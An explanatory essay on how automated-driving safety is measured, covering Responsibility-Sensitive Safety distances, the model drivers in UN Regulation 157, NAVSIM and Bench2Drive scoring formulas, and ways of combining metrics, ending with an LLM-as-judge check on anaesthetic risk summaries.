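Some runtime monitors use physics to check whether a vehicle is inside a safety envelope, a set of states from which a prescribed response avoids harm under stated assumptions. When one car follows another, the envelope is defined by a minimum distance and the response is to brake. If the assumptions hold, a car that brakes as soon as the distance becomes too short cannot hit the car ahead. This guarantee needs no accident statistics, but a few plausible changes to the assumptions can cut the required distance by almost two thirds.

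### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known safety envelope for driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as an alternative to counting accidents. They calculated that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that an automated car causes a thousandth as many deaths as human drivers do. They wanted to prove instead that the car's decisions never cause an accident.

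Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to keep a car from causing crashes. This is weaker than keeping it out of all crashes, because a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop its neighbours from swerving into it. RSS therefore turns the legal duty of care into mathematical rules about who is responsible. A car must not hit the one in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must take care where its view is blocked, and avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another. If all road users followed these rules and the model's assumptions held, there would be no crashes.

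Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require a rule to match people's understanding of reasonable care and to be practical to verify. They also require it to be useful, meaning that the car must drive with some agility. An overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and block traffic. Their example of a safe but useless rule forbids a lane change if any other driver would have to adjust. By their standard, an envelope that prevents every crash can still fail because it is too strict.

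Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each rule as a condition that the car can check from current positions and speeds, paired with a "proper response", such as braking. The proof shows that if the condition holds, starting the response now will avoid a collision. The proof holds however the car makes its other decisions, so engineers can use the rule to constrain a neural network that they could not verify directly. But it covers only the car's decisions, so the car could still hit a lorry that its sensors have missed.

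### The distance formula

For two cars in one lane, RSS assumes that the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The follower takes some time to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates throughout that time. It then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

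or zero if the result is negative. Here *v<sub>r</sub>* and *v<sub>f</sub>* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time, and *a* is the follower's greatest acceleration during that time. The follower's guaranteed braking is *b<sub>min</sub>*, and the leader's hardest braking is *b<sub>max</sub>*.

The proof depends on the leader braking harder than the follower. The gap is then smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so comparing their stopping distances is enough. The table shows this comparison for two cars travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a leader that can brake at up to 8 m/s². The cautious setting has a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 3 m/s² and guaranteed braking of 4 m/s². The permissive setting has a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and guaranteed braking of 6 m/s².

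| Part of the formula | Cautious setting | Permissive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered at the original speed while responding | 30.0 m | 15.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating while responding | 1.5 m | 0.2 m |
| Follower's braking distance | 136.1 m | 80.1 m |
| Leader's braking distance, subtracted | 56.2 m | 56.2 m |
| Safe distance | 111.4 m | 39.1 m |

Guaranteed braking affects the cautious distance most. Raising it from 4 to 6 m/s² shortens the distance by 45 metres. Halving the response time shortens it by 28 metres, and reducing the acceleration shortens it by less than 9 metres.

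Each of these values is plausible on its own. Hasuo describes the follower's braking rate as the hardest *comfortable* braking, which explains a value as low as 4 m/s². But most cars can brake much harder in an emergency, so the cautious setting leaves out much of their braking capacity. It also combines several worst cases by assuming that the follower is accelerating hard just as the leader makes an emergency stop, and then brakes only gently.

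The cautious distance gives a 3.7-second gap, and the permissive distance gives a 1.3-second gap. Instructors commonly teach learners to leave two seconds, which is 60 metres at this speed, and many drivers leave less.

The HighD recordings of German motorway traffic show how strict the cautious setting is. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) identifies 2,992 cut-ins in the recordings, where a car moves into the lane just ahead of another. In 362 of these, the car cutting in was slower than the car behind and left a gap of less than two seconds. All 362 would violate the cautious distance at any speed, but none ended in a collision. This doesn't prove that they were safe, but it does mean that a test based on the cautious setting would fail driving that people do every day.

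Long gaps also reduce road capacity. If every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the required distance at 30 metres per second, a lane would carry about 930 cars an hour under the cautious setting and 2,450 under the permissive one. A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000. In mixed traffic the loss might be smaller, because human drivers would move into the 111-metre gaps, but the automated car would then have to slow down repeatedly to restore its distance.

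### Choosing the parameters

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters trade safety against usefulness. A follower cannot know exactly how hard the car ahead can brake. Assuming it can brake very hard makes the assumption less likely to be violated, but also makes the driving extremely defensive. At the limit, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the cautious distance would be 168 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose reasonable values, with different ones for human and automated drivers and for wet or icy roads. Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues (2023) explain in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* that an industry standard, IEEE 2846, now sets out assumptions for such models.

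The values in use vary considerably. Hasuo quotes an example with a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and a leader that brakes at up to 8 m/s². At 30 metres per second, these values give a safe distance of 70 metres, roughly midway between the other two settings.

Another approach is to estimate the parameters from recorded traffic. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how surrounding vehicles will move, infers their acceleration, braking limits and sideways movement from their past trajectories, partly to make its RSS rules less conservative. This should produce distances closer to those people keep. But ordinary recordings contain few emergency stops. A driver who has braked at no more than 3 m/s² in the past minute may still brake at 8 m/s² in the next second, and underestimating the leader's braking limit weakens the safety guarantee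 more than underestimating any other parameter.

A car's own response time is easier to measure, and it can change during a trip. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) considers a car that sends some of its computing to a remote server, which saves energy but adds a wireless delay. Its system recalculates the safe distance for the longer response time. If the gap is too short for remote computing but long enough for the car to switch back and respond on its own, the situation is "guarded" and the car prepares to switch. If the gap is too short even for that, the car switches back and brakes.

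Suppose the response takes 0.8 seconds with the remote server and 0.6 seconds if the car has to switch back first. At 30 metres per second, with the other permissive values, the car could use the server freely at gaps above about 52 metres. It would prepare to switch back at gaps between 52 and 43 metres, and brake below 43. A fixed rule based on the slower response would make it brake at 52 metres. Dehler and colleagues report that their method was safer than existing ones in their experiments. They accept that the car can use the server less of the time and so loses some of the efficiency gain.

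### The model drivers in UN Regulation 157

Regulators face the same choice of assumptions when they decide which crashes an automated car should be able to avoid. United Nations Regulation 157, from 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's help. It originally applied only up to 60 km/h. An amendment adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

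The regulation requires the car to avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions, not every collision. According to the text from UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the regulation, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that this comparison could use almost any measure of performance, including accident statistics, broken traffic rules or changes in traffic flow.

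Testers can decide which crashes are preventable by simulating each situation with a model of a human driver. The automated car should avoid any crash that the model driver avoids, and in the remaining cases it only has to reduce the harm. The model driver's skill therefore sets the acceptance threshold. A slow, clumsy model makes the test lax because many crashes count as unpreventable, while one with superhuman foresight makes it strict.

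The regulation offers two such models, which can brake but not steer. The competent and careful driver, which Japan proposed, reacts late and brakes hard. The Fuzzy Safety Model, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, brakes gently before the situation becomes critical. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a situation can be partly dangerous instead of either safe or unsafe. One score from 0 to 1 measures the need to slow down as a precaution, and another measures the danger of an imminent crash. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes these rules for cut-ins.

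| | Competent and careful driver | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| What alerts the driver | The other car moves more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | The predicted paths of the two cars conflict |
| When the driver brakes | After 1.15 seconds, if the time to collision is below 2 seconds | When either danger score rises above zero |
| Strength of braking | 7.6 m/s² | Up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² if a crash is imminent |

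The 1.15 seconds consist of 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds before the brakes act. Braking builds up at the same rate in both models, and the careful driver reaches full force after 0.6 seconds.

Gentle braking also helps the traffic behind. When each driver in a line brakes a little harder than the one in front, a small slowdown can grow until cars further back have to stop, which engineers call string instability. The regulators who worked on the higher speed limit discussed anticipatory driving as a way to avoid it, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs.

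### How the models compare with RSS and with people

de Gelder and Op den Camp ran both model drivers through situations from the German motorway recordings, along with RSS and a simpler rule from the regulation that brakes when the time to collision falls below a threshold. The recordings contained no collisions. The researchers therefore repeated each situation with ten different starting gaps, from 2 seconds down to 0.2. Their results are useful for comparing the models but do not estimate how often any of them would crash on a real road.

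| Model driver | Crashes in 3,620 cut-ins | Crashes in 8,190 cases where the car ahead leaves the lane | Crashes in 4,820 cases where the car ahead brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision rule | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Competent and careful driver | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| RSS | 266 | 21 | 6 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 23 | 15 |

When the car ahead brakes, the careful driver crashes in 27 percent of the simulations, but RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model almost never do. The careful driver brakes only when the time to collision is low, and that measure doesn't account for the leader's braking. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 39 metres apart, and the leader starts braking at 8 m/s², the time to collision doesn't fall below 2 seconds until 1.7 seconds later. By then the gap is 27 metres and the closing speed is nearly 14 m/s. RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model start slowing down earlier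 because they treat a short gap as dangerous in itself.

But counting crashes favors cautious models, and the study did not measure how often each model braked unnecessarily. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) tested how well the models separate preventable from unpreventable situations in real traffic, and rated the Fuzzy Safety Model the most suitable of the four. RSS, like the two models then in the regulation, either does nothing or brakes fully, so it cannot represent a driver who eases off early. The 2022 study led to the Fuzzy Safety Model's inclusion in the proposed amendment, but its authors had also invented that model, and they tested it on everyday driving.

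Olleja and colleagues tested the two models on 38 near-crashes reconstructed from SHRP2, the American study of everyday driving. In each one, another vehicle had cut in and the driver had braked just in time. They removed the driver's braking and let each model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

The careful driver model crashed in three of those 24, each time with a car that moved sideways quickly, because the model takes the same time to react however suddenly the other car cuts in. It did not brake in four of the 38 events, and none of those four ended in a crash. In the other 34, it usually braked later than the real driver, by a median of half a second. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but it braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the real driver, and more than 2 seconds earlier in five events. It once braked for a car two lanes away.

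Two thirds of the real drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample is closer to average drivers, or even slightly worse ones, than to careful ones. If so, a model that crashes where these drivers did not is too lax a standard. The sample is small and excludes drivers who escaped by steering, so it cannot show how often the careful-driver model fails, but three such failures are enough to cast doubt on whether it represents a careful driver.

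The Fuzzy Safety Model can make the test too strict in a less obvious way. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts slightly towards the automated car, straightens, and a second later suddenly cuts in. A careful person might ignore the drift and then be unable to avoid the crash. The model brakes at the drift, so it is already further back when the other car cuts in. The collision then counts as preventable, and an automated car that drove as well as a careful person would fail the test.

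In many crashes, whether the automated car is judged to be at fault can depend on which model the tester uses. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to cause crashes that the automated car should have been able to avoid. A car following the Fuzzy Safety Model would have avoided 88.7 percent of the resulting city crashes, compared with 79.7 percent for the Japanese careful driver model and 97.1 percent for RSS. All three models would have avoided 73.8 percent of the crashes, and all three would have failed to avoid 2.2 percent. The models disagreed on the remaining 24 percent. The share of disputed crashes on real roads could be quite different, because these crashes are artificial and the training used the Fuzzy Safety Model as its main reference.

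### Simplified scenarios

Simplifying the scenario can also change the result, even if the model driver stays the same. A recording gives the position of every vehicle many times a second. Testers usually reduce this to a few numbers, such as the starting speeds and the average braking, so that they can vary them to create new tests and estimate how common each combination is. De Gelder and Op den Camp's study mainly aimed to check how this reduction affects the results.

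They simulated each situation twice, once with the recorded movements and once with a simplified version, and checked whether the model driver failed in both. A collision, a time to collision below 1 second, and a need to brake close to the car's limit each counted as a failure.

Simplifying the way a car brakes hid many failures. The regulation's approach describes a braking car by its initial speed, final speed and average deceleration. For example, a lead car travelling at 30 metres per second might brake at 8 m/s² for two seconds and then at 2 m/s² for two more, covering 68 metres. If it braked at the average rate of 5 m/s² for the same four seconds, it would reach the same final speed but cover 80 metres. The simplification therefore gives the car behind 12 metres more room, and a crash that happens with the recorded braking may not happen in the simplified version.

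Other simplifications created failures. Some versions of the cut-in moved the other car into the lane instantly, which gave the model driver less time to react and produced many dangerous situations that did not occur with the recorded movements. If testers use the model driver to decide which crashes are preventable, they can end up excusing a crash that a careful driver would have avoided in a real cut-in. Simplifications that hide failures make an unavoidable crash look preventable, but they also make the test easier for the automated car, so their overall effect on the test's strictness is hard to predict.

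No simplification worked best in every case. Adding the other car's acceleration improved the results for cut-ins. A statistical method that compresses the recorded movements into four or five numbers generally did better still, and with five numbers it worked best when the car ahead braked. It did poorly when the car ahead left the lane. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require manufacturers to justify their simplifications for the system, scenario and metric in question.

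### What a conditional guarantee is worth

Critics can object that a proof is of little use if its assumptions fail, which can happen in many ways on the road. A car that keeps the permissive distance of 39 metres and obeys every rule can still hit the car ahead at about 12 metres per second (42 km/h) if that car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. If the car ahead runs into a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the impact speed can be 26 metres per second. Under RSS, the following car would not be responsible for either crash.

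Defenders of RSS can reply that every driver and every driving system makes assumptions, and that RSS at least expresses them as numbers. A neural network trained to follow other cars also depends on some assumption about how hard they will brake, but nobody can look it up. Engineers can compare the RSS value with recordings from a fleet. Because most hard stops end safely, lead cars braking harder than the assumed 8 m/s² should be much more common than crashes, so engineers can find a wrong assumption before it kills anyone. With Dehler and colleagues' system, a car can even check one assumption, its own response time, while driving.

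This reply is convincing for the follower's own response time and brakes, which its maker can test. It is weaker for the car ahead, whose tyres and brakes the follower cannot inspect. Recordings can show how often leaders brake harder than the rule assumes, but they can't predict whether the next one will. A generous margin elsewhere in the rule can help. With the cautious gap of 111 metres, a follower that can brake at 6 m/s² would stop about 34 metres short of a leader that braked at 10 m/s², even after accelerating for a second. The gap is that long because the rule assumes the follower brakes unrealistically gently, an assumption that would also cut the lane's capacity to 930 cars an hour.

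RSS also gives no probability that its assumptions will hold. The test in Regulation 157 is whether the overall risk is higher than with a careful human driver, and a proof that the car never causes a rear-end crash under certain conditions is not enough to establish that. Someone still has to estimate how often those conditions fail and how bad the resulting crashes are.

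## Combining several metrics into one verdict

Following distance, crash counts and progress each measure one aspect of driving, and a developer who improves only one of them can make the others much worse. For example, a simulated car that never moves has no at-fault collisions, so if that were the only metric, it would score at least as well as any car that drove.

A measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, a general problem known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tended to break down when policymakers relied on them for control. Machine learning makes the problem worse because training searches for whatever raises the score, including behaviour that nobody had in mind when they chose the score.

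A single metric can mislead even if nobody tries to game it. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares several driving programs on simulated routes. The program with the best comfort score completed only 7.27 percent of the routes without a violation, while the best program overall completed 55 percent. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a similar failure in tests that score a planned path by its distance from the path a human took. In nuScenes, a popular set of driving recordings, the car drives straight in about three quarters of the scenes. A network given only the car's own motion, with no information about the road, achieved state-of-the-art scores.

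### Weighted sums

Developers combine several metrics. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Naidja, Font et al., 2025) puts safety, comfort and travel time into one function for judging a planned path. Its safety term uses only the most dangerous moment, so a long safe stretch cannot make up for one close pass.

A weighted sum has no such protection between its terms. Each sub-score *s* has a weight *w*, and the total is

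$$\text{total} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a weighted average gives avoiding a crash a weight of 5, progress 5 and comfort 2. A car that drives quickly and smoothly but hits someone scores 7/12, or 0.58. A car that never moves gets the same score, because it loses only the 5 points for progress.

Raising the weight for avoiding a crash to 50 reduces the crashing car's score to 0.12, but the stationary car then scores 0.91. A weighted sum always allows enough success on some metrics to make up for failure on another, and changing the weights only changes how much success is needed.

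### Gates

A gate is a sub-score that cuts the whole score, often to zero, when a rule is broken. NAVSIM, the benchmark that the 2024 paper introduced, combines gates with a weighted average. It gives a planner, the software that chooses the car's path, a short piece of a real sensor recording and asks once for a path covering the next four seconds. A simulated car then follows that path while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. This is more informative than comparing the path with a human's, but it is not full closed-loop testing, because the other road users cannot react. The score for each scene is

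$$NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

- *NC* (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- *DAC* (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- *TTC* is 1 if the time to collision stays above a set limit, and 0 otherwise.
- *C* (comfort) is 1 if the acceleration, and how abruptly it changes, stay within limits, and 0 otherwise.
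- *EP* (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a reference planner could safely cover.

The formula is a faster version of the closed-loop score in nuPlan, an older simulator and set of recordings, and it uses nuPlan's weights. *NAVSIM* reports that equal weights would not have changed the top three entries in its 2024 competition.

Within a scene, no amount of progress can make up for hitting a pedestrian. But a gate works only if its rule covers the right cases. NAVSIM does not count a collision as the car's fault if the car is stationary or if another vehicle hits it from behind, so a planner can ignore the traffic behind it with little effect on its score. A car that stays at rest throughout a scene where progress was possible can score 7/12 (0.58), while a planner that always keeps the same speed and direction averages only 0.21.

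The original formula also leaves out traffic lights. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes the second version, which adds gates for obeying traffic lights and driving in the correct direction, and weighted terms for lane keeping and a further measure of comfort. This version also waives a penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule (*SafeDrive*, 2026). That avoids penalising the planner where the map is wrong or the rule made no sense, but it also means the planner isn't penalised for repeating a human's mistake.

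### How averaging lets progress pay for crashes

NAVSIM calculates a score for each scene and then averages the scores over about 12,000 scenes. A crash reduces that scene's score to zero but has little effect on the average. The table shows three invented planners whose other sub-scores are perfect.

| Planner | Scenes with a crash | Progress | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timid | 0% | 0.60 | 0.83 |
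| Steady | 1% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Brisk | 5% | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The timid planner scores (5 + 2 + 5 × 0.60)/12, or about 0.83, in every scene. The brisk planner scores 0.98 in 95 percent of scenes and zero in the rest, where it crashes, so it ranks first with an average of about 0.93. It crashes once in every 80 seconds of simulated driving, yet it would have to crash in nearly 15 percent of scenes to rank below the timid planner. At scores this high, crashing in an extra 1 percent of scenes lowers the average score by no more than a 0.024 drop in progress would.

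Leading planners show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Human drivers score 94.8 out of 100 on the benchmark, with no at-fault collisions and a progress score of 87.5. The best planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) scores 94.6, with a collision score of 99.1 and a progress score of 91.6. Partly because it covers more distance, it nearly matches the humans' overall score despite causing a collision in at least 0.9 percent of scenes. The comparison favors the humans because the benchmark's makers removed every scene in which the human driver scored below 80, including any in which the human crashed.

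A collision score close to 100 also sounds safer than it is. According to *SafeDrive*, a score of 99.5 corresponds to 61 collisions in 12,146 scenes, or about one for every 13 minutes of simulated driving. This is not an estimate of crashes on the road, because the scenes are deliberately difficult and the other vehicles cannot brake to avoid the car.

*S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to averaged sub-scores instead of to each scene. SafeDrive's published averages would give 90.9, but its actual score is 91.6 because failures tend to occur together. A scene in which the car leaves the road and hits something scores zero, the same as if only one had happened, but multiplying the averages penalises it twice.

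Goodhart's law applies here too, because many planners now optimise the score directly. The winner of the 2024 competition learned to predict the sub-scores of many possible paths and used the predictions to help choose among them. SafeDrive also predicts the sub-scores. Such planners will make any trade-off between crashes and progress that the formula allows.

### Ranked rules

A rulebook prevents good performance on a minor rule from making up for a worse violation of a more important one. It is a set of driving rules ranked by importance, each with a measure of how badly a path violates it. Developers compare two paths on the most important rule and consult the next rule only if the paths are tied. This is called a lexicographic comparison because a dictionary orders words the same way, by their first letter and then their second.

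*Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (Collin, Bilka and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a parked car in a narrow lane. The rules, in order of priority, are to keep clear of other objects, stay in the lane, and reach the destination as quickly as possible.

| Path | Keeps clear | Stays in lane | Reaches destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the parked car | Yes | Yes | Never |
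| Pull out around it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Drive straight past | No | Yes | Yes |

The first rule eliminates driving straight past, and the second eliminates pulling out, so the best remaining path is to stop behind the parked car forever. In a wider lane, the car could pull out without crossing the line, and that path would be the best under the same rules.

When rules are ranked by priority, a tiny advantage on a higher rule outweighs any failure on a lower one. If one path is too close to other objects 2.9 percent of the time and another 3.0 percent of the time, the first ranks higher even if it takes an hour longer. The timid planner from the invented examples would rank first under a rulebook with crashes at the top, even if it made no progress.

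Collin and colleagues treat such results as a reason to revise the rules. For example, the required clearance could depend on speed, so that the car may creep past the parked one. Developers can also leave some rules unranked against each other, which gives the car more freedom but leaves some paths without an agreed ranking. A rulebook's strength is that its priorities are explicit, so engineers and regulators can argue about whether crossing a line is worse than blocking the road.

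### Separate minimum requirements

A regulator that only wants to know whether a system is acceptable can set a threshold for each metric instead of ranking the systems. It would then reject any system that misses a threshold, however well that system does on the other metrics. If it allowed crashes in at most 1 percent of the scenes and required progress of at least 0.75, only the steady planner would pass. The timid planner would fail because it is too slow, even though it never crashed, and the brisk planner would fail because it crashed too often.

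Minimum requirements don't distinguish between planners that meet them. If the requirement allows crashes in up to 1 percent of scenes, a planner that crashes in 1 percent and one that never crashes both pass, so the requirement gives a manufacturer no reason to improve further. The requirements must also cover everything that matters. Collin and colleagues suggest that a path might pass if it breaks neither of the two higher rules, but a car that stops forever would then pass, because neither rule requires it to reach its destination.

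Each added test makes the full set harder to pass, even if the test itself is modest. If an acceptable system has a 95 percent chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only about a 60 percent chance of passing them all. A regulator that keeps adding tests should therefore check how many acceptable systems the full set would reject.

### Pareto fronts

A Pareto front avoids weights and priorities. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The front consists of the options that no other option dominates. All three invented planners are on it, because each step from timid to brisk increases both progress and crashes. A fourth planner with crashes in 6 percent of scenes and progress of 0.90 would not be on the front, because the brisk planner is better on both metrics.

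A Pareto front is useful for discarding bad options, but it keeps any option that has the best score on one metric, however poor its other scores are. For example, a car that never moves is on the front if no other car is as safe. Somebody still has to choose between the remaining options, and adding metrics usually leaves more of them.

Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, applied the idea to recordings of automated cars in Washington, D.C. They scored each moment for safety, for efficiency (a short gap to the car ahead and little disturbance to the car behind) and for "interaction", measured by how smooth the driving was. Only 43 moments, or 0.23 percent, were on the Pareto front. They conclude that automated cars rarely achieve the best balance, and they prefer studying such trade-offs to ranking cars by a single score.

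The small percentage is weak evidence for that conclusion. The dataset must contain about 18,700 moments, and about 55 of them would be on the Pareto front if the three scores were independent random numbers. Two of the three scores are also averages of other measurements, so a good score can hide a bad measurement.

### Does the combined score predict driving?

NAVSIM takes much less computation than closed-loop testing, so developers want to know whether its score predicts how a planner drives when the simulated world responds. *NAVSIM* tested this with 151 planners in the nuPlan simulator. For every type of planner, the NAVSIM score matched nuPlan's closed-loop score better than the older distance-based score did. But the NAVSIM and nuPlan scores share most of their design, so some agreement was to be expected.

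Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a more independent comparison in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, using published results from Bench2Drive. This benchmark runs planners on 220 short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator in which other vehicles react. The benchmark's main metric, the Driving Score, is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light.

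These penalties are soft gates, and they allow some odd trade-offs. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route gets 50 points, the same as a car that drives faultlessly but stops halfway. A car that runs two red lights and finishes gets 49, slightly less than the car that hits a pedestrian. Bench2Drive also reports a Success Rate, which sets minimum requirements by counting only routes that the car completes in time and without a violation.

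Wang and colleagues found eight planners with complete results on both benchmarks.

| Planner | NAVSIM collision score | NAVSIM progress | NAVSIM total | Bench2Drive Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
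| WoTE | 98.5 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 97.8 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation between the NAVSIM total and the Driving Score was 0.90. Among its sub-scores, the correlation was 0.83 for progress, 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. Distance from a human's path had no significant correlation with the Driving Score in a partly different group of seven planners.

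The collision correlation of 0.45 is too uncertain to show that avoiding collisions hardly matters in closed-loop driving. With only eight planners, its rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, which includes the correlation for progress. Leaving out SafeDrive alone raises the collision correlation to about 0.67.

The collision scores also vary little. All except SafeDrive's lie between 97.8 and 98.6, and five of the eight are within 0.3 points of one another. NAVSIM reports that one planner's collision score varied by the same 0.3 points when it was trained three times with different random seeds, so the order of those five planners may be mostly chance. Progress scores vary by more than 12 points, which gives them a much better chance of being predictive.

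### Is SafeDrive too cautious?

SafeDrive has the best collision score of the eight planners and ranks third on the NAVSIM total, but only fifth on the Driving Score. According to Wang and colleagues, it ranks lower there because it avoids other vehicles so cautiously that it drives too slowly in closed-loop tests and incurs penalties for low speed and for running out of time. They suggest that small delays add up on a longer route, where a slow car may miss a green light and fall further behind.

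The table does not support this explanation, plausible as it is. SafeDrive's progress score of 84.3 is higher than Hydra-NeXt's 81.8 and VADv2's 82.3, yet both of those planners beat it on Bench2Drive. If slow driving caused SafeDrive's fall, they should have fallen too. SafeDrive's published failures also include one that more caution might have prevented, in which the planner drove past a stopped vehicle with a slightly open door and hit a pedestrian who was getting out.

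Slow driving may not reduce the scores in question. *Hydra-NeXt* (2025) describes two ways to calculate the Driving Score. The CARLA protocol penalizes low speed, while the Bench2Drive protocol reports speed separately as Efficiency and relaxes the time limit. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also says that Bench2Drive leaves speed out of the Driving Score. Wang and colleagues say they used results from the Bench2Drive protocol, yet they blame a speed penalty that this protocol excludes.

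The SafeDrive paper lists a penalty of 0.70 for driving too slowly among the components of its Driving Score. If its own result of 66.8 includes that penalty, the comparison with the other planners is unfair. Hydra-NeXt, for example, scores 73.9 under the Bench2Drive protocol but 65.9 under the CARLA protocol, slightly below SafeDrive. But the SafeDrive paper gives UniAD's score as 45.8, which matches the Bench2Drive protocol, rather than the 37.7 UniAD gets under the CARLA protocol. SafeDrive's own result therefore probably follows the Bench2Drive protocol as well.

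Caution could still reduce SafeDrive's score in other ways, for example if the planner gets stuck and never finishes a route. Its Efficiency score would help settle this, but the SafeDrive paper reports only the Driving Score and Success Rate. Other explanations are at least as likely. SafeDrive used three cameras and planned four seconds ahead on NAVSIM, but used four cameras and planned three seconds ahead on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues also note that a single planner's Driving Score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and SafeDrive is only 7 points behind Hydra-NeXt.

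The diagnosis matters because Wang and colleagues recommend adding a penalty for slow driving to NAVSIM, which would make progress more valuable in a score where it can already offset crashes. They also show that a simpler product, *NC* × *DAC* × *EP*, predicts the Driving Score as well as the full formula does. They propose it only as a diagnostic to use alongside the official score. It would be a worse target for developers, because the brisk planner could crash in 37 percent of scenes before scoring below the timid one, compared with 15 percent under the full formula. The product's correlation with the Driving Score stays at 0.90 when they remove the collision score, which shows that a metric can predict the Driving Score well and still reveal little about crashes.

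### A missed drug in an anaesthetic assessment

Weighted scores can also hide a dangerous error in medicine. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines whether one language model could check another's work before an operation. Its example is a patient who once received bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave the lungs sensitive to oxygen for life. Anaesthetists routinely give patients extra oxygen, which can severely damage the lungs of someone who has had the drug. Many of the reported cases were fatal.

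Clegg and colleagues built a prototype in which one language model plays the anaesthetist and summarises a patient's risks from their record. Other models play specialists, such as a heart or lung doctor, and write their own summaries from the same record. A judge model then compares the anaesthetist's summary with each specialist's and calculates a score from 0 to 100.

| Sub-score | Weight |
|---|---|
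| Coverage of the specialist's risks | 30% |
| Critical items | 30% |
| Correctness and specificity | 20% |
| Order of priorities | 10% |
| Agreement on actions | 10% |

A score of 90 or more counts as high agreement, 70 to 89 as medium and 40 to 69 as low. To stop good sub-scores from hiding a dangerous omission, the system caps the critical-items sub-score at 0.40 after one major miss and at 0.20 after several. After any major miss, it also caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a person for review.

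Suppose a specialist model lists ten critical risks, including bleomycin, and the anaesthetist model's summary is perfect except that it omits bleomycin.

| How the system treats the omission | Total | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as one missing item in ten | 94 | High |
| Limits the critical-items sub-score to 0.40 | 79 | Medium |
| Also limits the total to 69 | 69 | Low, with human review |
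| Does not notice, because the specialist model missed it too | 100 | High |

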